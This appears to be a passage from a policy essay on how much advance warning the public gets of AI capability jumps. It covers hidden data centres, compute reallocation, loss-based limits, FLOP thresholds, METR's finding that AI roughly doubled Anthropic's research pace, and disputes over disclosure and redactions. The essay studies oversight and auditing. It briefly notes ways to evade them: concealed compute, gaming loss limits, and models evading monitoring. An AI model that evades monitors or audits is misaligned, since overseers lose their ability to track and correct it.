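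Paper records add detail. Applications for air permits list generators and turbines, and utilities' filings show how much power a customer has asked for and when. Companies tell their investors about leases and large purchases. Aerial surveys can sometimes reveal what these records leave out. In spring 2025 an environmental group flew over the first Memphis site with a thermal camera and found 33 turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied to run only 15.

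How easily outsiders could find a hidden site depends mostly on its size. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A million of them would need 1.4 gigawatts, which is more than the average demand of a million American homes, and no government could easily explain a new power line of that size. A hundred thousand would need 140 megawatts, about as much as a small aluminium smelter. A government could put those inside an existing industrial complex, where the heat and the power lines would look normal.

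Satellites would help with such a site only if somebody already knew where to look. Chip sales might be a better lead, since few companies make the most advanced AI chips, though a country that made its own could avoid those sales. Even openly built capacity is only partly mapped. Epoch's public collection of large sites covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025.

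### Eight times the computing in the same building

Suppose a company has a million chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and its software keeps them doing useful work 40 percent of the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

A run that used all the company's chips would take about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 170 times the training compute of GPT-4. But a company rarely gives all its chips to one run, because it also needs them to serve customers, try out ideas and train smaller models. If its biggest run normally gets 10 percent of the chips, that run uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company raises the share to 80 percent, the run uses 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much, without any new construction that would show up in satellite images. The power bill might hardly change either, because the chips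 were already busy.

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so an eightfold increase equals 15 to 18 months of growth at that rate. This is a small step by historical standards, but it could happen without any warning to outsiders.

Customers might notice if the chips were taken from the service they use, since it would slow down or get more expensive, but not if they were taken from other research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company racing ahead spends 66 percent of its computing on making its AI more capable, which leaves plenty to move around. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it and on which model, so that auditors can check how the computing is divided. They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent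 even if a company tried to cheat.

### Kaplan's figures

Even if outsiders knew exactly how much computing a company had used, they would still not know how good the model was. The best evidence comes from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was replying to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies slow down by agreeing not to go beyond certain levels of pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

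Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its developers want. The pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of this second stage.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

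| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 was no better at predicting text than GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss (text-prediction error) could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum.

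The two companies measure loss on different text, so we can compare loss between models only within each company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the ability scores come from tests with different settings. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so part of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from extra computing that the loss figures do not reflect. Somebody who counted the total computing power would have seen that part.

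Kaplan's disclosure about total compute therefore casts more doubt on outside forecasts. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high.

Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) had put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, which was too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion started by backslashN (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov made a more careful estimate that also turned out too high. He had worked backwards from Anthropic's prices and guessed that it used about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing for its Opus 4 models, but he cut this to 25,000 after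 the disclosure. To get from a price to a training run, he had to guess the model's size, how much text it had learned from, how efficiently the chips ran and what number format they used. Several modest errors in the same direction can easily double the answer.

"Better algorithms" also covers much work on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may differ at full scale. But a company doesn't need a construction permit to filter its text better, so permits give no warning of that kind of improvement.

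Outsiders can be late to notice even a sharp change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. The public found out in November, when OpenAI published the numbers.

An outsider can still learn something about the pace of AI progress over several years by counting data centres. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the same premise and conclude that if spending on chips slows, progress in AI ability will slow too. But an outsider cannot work out from a single data centre when a particular ability will arrive.

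### Laws that count operations

Several laws use training compute to identify which AI models need special attention. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks above 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

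SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the aim is to gather evidence for later policy, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach works less well if the most interesting models fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Pho (2026) reported one such gap in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since said that relying on this threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

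Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks this could affect his company more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden small developers, who can less easily afford the paperwork. That may be true, but his case also relied on a hundredfold gap between the threshold and the leading models, and the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models.

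A lower line only buys time. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The time until somebody can reach it with 10^25 depends on how fast methods improve:

| Fall in the compute needed each year | Source of the estimate | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | older research covering 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 10 months |
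| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months |

The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The highest two come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. These faster rates matter most to a regulator who worries about followers, since matching an existing model is usually easier than building the first one. At 60-fold a year, the extra coverage from the lower threshold would be gone by the end of a seven-month legislative debate.

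The same change makes hidden projects easier. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts. backslashN worries about international agreements that would let researchers publish new algorithms freely while inspectors watched every computing site large enough to use them. Inspectors might now have to watch many sites. Nesov replied that the most dangerous abilities may still need more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, inspectors would have longer to prepare, though only until methods improved again.

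Measures other than training compute have their own problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies can game a limit on loss. For instance, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would be misleadingly high. Kaplan would combine several measures, including the finished model's ability score and tests of whether it can evade monitoring. These are closer to what regulators care about, but most can be taken only once the model exists. A training-compute threshold can give notice months earlier, though compute is less relevant to regulators' concerns.

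### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave selected users a model called Claude Mythos. It was very good at breaking into computer systems, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress had sped up. The writer Benjamin Todd examined the evidence for this soon afterwards.

Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's index, which was on trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and to tasks an AI carries out over many steps. A reader corrected him, pointing out that the estimate for Epoch's index was only a conversion of Anthropic's own data, so the two results are not independent.

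Even the larger figure puts Mythos only four months ahead of schedule in general ability, far short of a ten-year jump. Its jump in hacking might have been much larger, but an average of many tests can't show whether it was.

Todd offers four explanations. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging behind. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large training run, which would fit with a price about five times as high. Third, the model could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, that carry over from short tasks to long ones. Fourth, AI could already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd considers the first two most likely. He rules out none of the four, but he is sceptical of the last because he thinks AI had made overall progress perhaps 1.2 times faster, and the result would have required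 a speed-up of about three times.

The idea that skills carry over also has a problem, as another reader noted. Being able to finish a task lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years.

Later evidence also favours the less exciting explanations. If Mythos had been the start of a steep climb, the models that followed should have moved further above the trend. In September, the top score on Epoch's index was 166, about 5 points above Mythos's score five months earlier. At the pace since 2024, about 15 points a year, the expected rise was about 6 points. The comparison is rough, because Mythos's score was a conversion and probably a little high, but it shows no sign of a steeper climb.

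The blogger nostalgebraist has a more specific version of the catching-up explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, he asks why the second speedup couldn't be the same advance reaching Anthropic later. If he is right, outsiders had more than a year's notice from OpenAI's results. They had much less if the large training run explains more of the speedup, because they could have known that Anthropic was adding chips but not how many it was giving to this one model.

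### Forecasters who could see the spending

Companies announced their data centres loudly, and anybody could read about the money. Most forecasters still expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
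| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

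Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better, though the last row comes from a survey of more than a thousand of them. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

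In March 2025 Todd correctly predicted that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for AI agents would all keep producing gains. He went wrong in turning these inputs into numerical forecasts. Nobody knew then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent may later raise it from 10 to 20 percent, rather than from 10 to 12.

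Over shorter periods, forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and the models reached 72.6. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82. The FrontierMath forecast was easier because OpenAI had already announced that o3 scored 24 percent, so forecasters had a recent result to start from and only a year to cover, which left less room for error.

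Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have a large effect on employment or GDP by late 2026, so economists who planned around the consensus would have done well so far. Mathematicians who relied on the researchers' survey, however, would have expected to wait another 28 years.

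## What happens to warning when AI does the research?

When AI systems do AI research, outsiders will probably get less warning of an advance, because the remaining work goes faster and most of it happens inside companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mainly because of AI. At that pace, a year of warning becomes about six months. The public gets even less, because it usually learns about a model after the company's own staff have started using it.

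### Buying ideas with computing power

In most of the historical cases, ideas and large investments left different traces. Clifford Cocks needed only paper for his cipher, while Brunel needed a shipyard. A company whose AI does research can use computing power to produce ideas, so a single advance can come from both ideas and investment. Outsiders may see no trace of either, because the research happens inside a data centre that already exists.

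OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the clearest example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether they can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found the proof in 88 hours. That adds up to about a hundred years of continuous work.

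If we sort jumps by whichever source came first, this one counts as a concentrated investment, because OpenAI set the agents to work before they had a proof. But outsiders got none of the notice they get when a large ship or bridge is being built. Somebody watching OpenAI's data centres by satellite would probably have seen nothing unusual.

Careful outsiders could have expected AI to solve much harder problems soon, because its scores on FrontierMath had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and were still climbing. But they could not have predicted the particular problem or month from those scores, and AI researchers had expected a result of this kind in about 2054. A few mathematicians may have known more. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right,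 the best early sign was private research that only a few specialists knew about.

Mathematics as a whole also sped up. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), forum user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. At the earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so by AI Impacts' method this is a jump of at least 33 years. The size of the jump depends on the list, which ranks problems by how often papers mention them and so measures fame better than difficulty. The first results in the wave gave some warning of the later ones, but only to people who already took AI mathematics seriously.

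### AI that improves AI

Better AI software can make the next improvement easier to find, whereas a proof about fluids does not make the next proof easier. If AI does the research, an improvement in AI software also improves the researchers, who can then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress that comes from this loop alone, without more chips.

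Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once a company has AI that can do all of its research. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as able as the human but thinks 30 times as fast. They keep computing power fixed from then on and assume that nobody pauses the work to check safety or legal risks. "Software" in their model means everything that makes AI better except computing power, including algorithms, data and training methods.

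Their central parameter, r, is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the thinking that goes into improving it. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, and people working side by side get in one another's way, so both effects make r smaller. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down after the initial speed-up. More exactly, each doubling takes

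2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much researchers working in parallel add.

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also estimate that fully automated research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The table starts from that eightfold speedup, uses a p of 0.3 for illustration and leaves out any upper limit on how good software can get. A thousandfold gain in efficiency equals about three years of overall AI progress at recent rates.

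| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 percent longer | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3 percent shorter | about 8 months |
| 3.6 | 14 percent shorter | 5 months |

Whether r is 1 or 1.2 makes little difference over the first thousandfold gain, because most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost. The value of r matters more after that. In the full model, r also falls as software approaches a limit, which the two researchers guess is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away.

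They estimate about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. Even ten years of progress in one year would fall just short of AI Impacts' standard for a jump, because subtracting the year that passed leaves nine. But AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and this time it would start from AI that already matches human researchers.

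Davidson and Houlden describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Their assumption that software accounts for half of recent progress may be too cautious. Kaplan's evidence suggests a larger share, in which case the same boost to software would speed up overall AI progress by more. The model starts only when AI can do all of a company's research, so it doesn't predict when that will happen.

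### The objection that experiments need chips

The main objection to the loop is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would go beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The disagreement is largely about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equations it always can, with diminishing returns. If thinking and computing count equally, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times as much research. A sceptic would say some experiments have no substitute. A project that spends 60 percent of its time waiting for experiments would go less than 1.7 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

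Ryan Greenblatt used similar reasoning in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which gives his guesses about the state of AI at the start of April. He thought that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but sped up AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. He reasoned that engineering is just one part of research, and that better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments. Seven months later, METR published a much higher estimate.

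### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment.

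METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well.

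When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so some of the increase could be catching up, as nostalgebraist suggested for Mythos. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

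METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so an outsider counting chips would have missed it. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If we apply that share to the 1.9 figure, Anthropic without AI's help would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 percent is a judgement, because METR could not measure AI's share directly, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause.

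The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this doesn't necessarily make the models improve 12 times faster, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for chips.

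METR's findings weaken the strongest form of the objection about experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain. He still thinks the shortage could start to matter later, and he notes that many of the best new algorithms might depend on scale, in which case researchers would find fewer if training runs stopped growing.

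Anthropic was still adding computing power during the period METR studied, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if a company had to rely on software alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the details.

### How much notice remains

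Suppose that, at the old pace, an important new ability would arrive twelve months after insiders first saw signs of it, and that outsiders learned of those signs three months after insiders. If research speeds up but the delay in telling outsiders stays the same, the public loses a larger share of its notice than the company does:

| Pace of progress | Insiders' warning | Outsiders' warning |
|---|---|---|
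| Old pace | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.1 times (METR's lowest estimate) | 10.9 months | 7.9 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest estimate) | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |

When research moves at 1.9 times its old pace, insiders lose a little under half their warning and outsiders lose almost two thirds. The three-month delay is only an example, but with any fixed delay, outsiders lose a larger share of their warning than insiders do. To prevent this, companies would have to disclose what they know sooner as their research speeds up.

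The calculation applies only to work that AI speeds up. A new data centre still needs a building and a power supply, so a capability that depends on one would come with at least a year's notice. The people who have to prepare may not get faster either. NIST took eight years to agree on its first post-quantum standards, and doubling the speed of AI research would not by itself shorten a similar process.

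A steady 1.9-fold pace, like the faster progress since 2024, is not yet a jump, because AI would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead. It could get there much sooner if the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the same unknowns as Davidson and Houlden's r. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

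### Signs inside the companies

The earliest signs of faster progress are now in data that only AI companies have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Even a perfect record of public models would miss the period before release, when employees may already have been using a model for a long time.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's scores for unreleased internal models undercut the argument that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument could be made only if the internal models were left out.

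Companies may also release fewer of their best models. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that in late November a British member of parliament asked the government about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model. Holding back a model may well be safer for the public, but anyone who measures progress by product launches will then underestimate how far AI has advanced.

Outsiders had some information. In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's published figures to estimate how much coding agents had helped the company's researchers. Anthropic said it was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if the quality of the code had not changed, the researchers' output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to slow down.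 That month the company estimated in a document about Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast.

Well-informed people still expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He found their surprise puzzling, since people inside the companies had been warning about this for some time. But companies have reasons to exaggerate how good their AI is, so outsiders had some justification for waiting for evidence.

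Anthropic's public statements show how much a small change of wording can matter. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

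The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company must judge whether ability is growing twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, and whether this is plausibly because AI is automating research. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

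The threshold is hard to use as a warning because reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. People could argue for months about whether progress has reached twice the old rate while AI keeps improving.

### Can disclosure restore the warning?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research their AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also published its own figures, and Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research in September, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum.

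A single figure like this does not reveal the pace of progress, because AI might be leading the least important quarter of the work. A series of figures would be more useful. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If later figures were well above or below his projection, outsiders would know to change their plans. They would still have to trust the company's definitions, and the company has reasons to choose ones that overstate AI's role, to attract investors, or understate it, to avoid regulation.

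Outside evaluators can check such claims, and METR has done so more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. METR's later assessment gave the public an independent estimate of acceleration, which satellite imagery could not have provided. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

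METR's experience also shows the limits of this arrangement. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer. Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic offered one team member a job during the process, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

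Evaluation also takes time. METR published its findings on 5 November, twelve weeks after starting and about thirteen months after the acceleration began. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI companies make as much progress in twelve weeks as they used to make in more than five months. Evaluators who stay on site and report every month would give earlier notice than a team that comes in for one long study.

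Records of how a company uses its computing power might reveal a change sooner, because the company has to give its AI researchers chips before they can discover anything. Dean and Larsen suggest that every two weeks, companies publish how they divide their computing power, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company says do not make AI more capable. They want false reports to carry legal penalties. A company could still rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something else, and Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown.

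Fortnightly records would show a lasting shift towards automated research, but not a short burst of it. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days for the Navier–Stokes proof, so the work could have started and finished between disclosures. To catch a project that quick, an auditor would need to see the logs as the company made them.

The hardest question is who may see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers go faster. This reason has merit beyond Anthropic's commercial interest, because if the details would speed up rivals, publishing them could leave everyone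 with less warning. Szilard had a similar worry in 1939, when he asked physicists to withhold their findings about neutrons.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to hand over the full report, but said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify.

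Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that reasons for not publishing something don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for the full report by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and use a subpoena, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. A rival cannot copy what a committee keeps secret. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but governments already handle more dangerous secrets. Confidential access would give officials the same warning the company's evaluators get, but everyone else would still depend on what officials decided to tell them.
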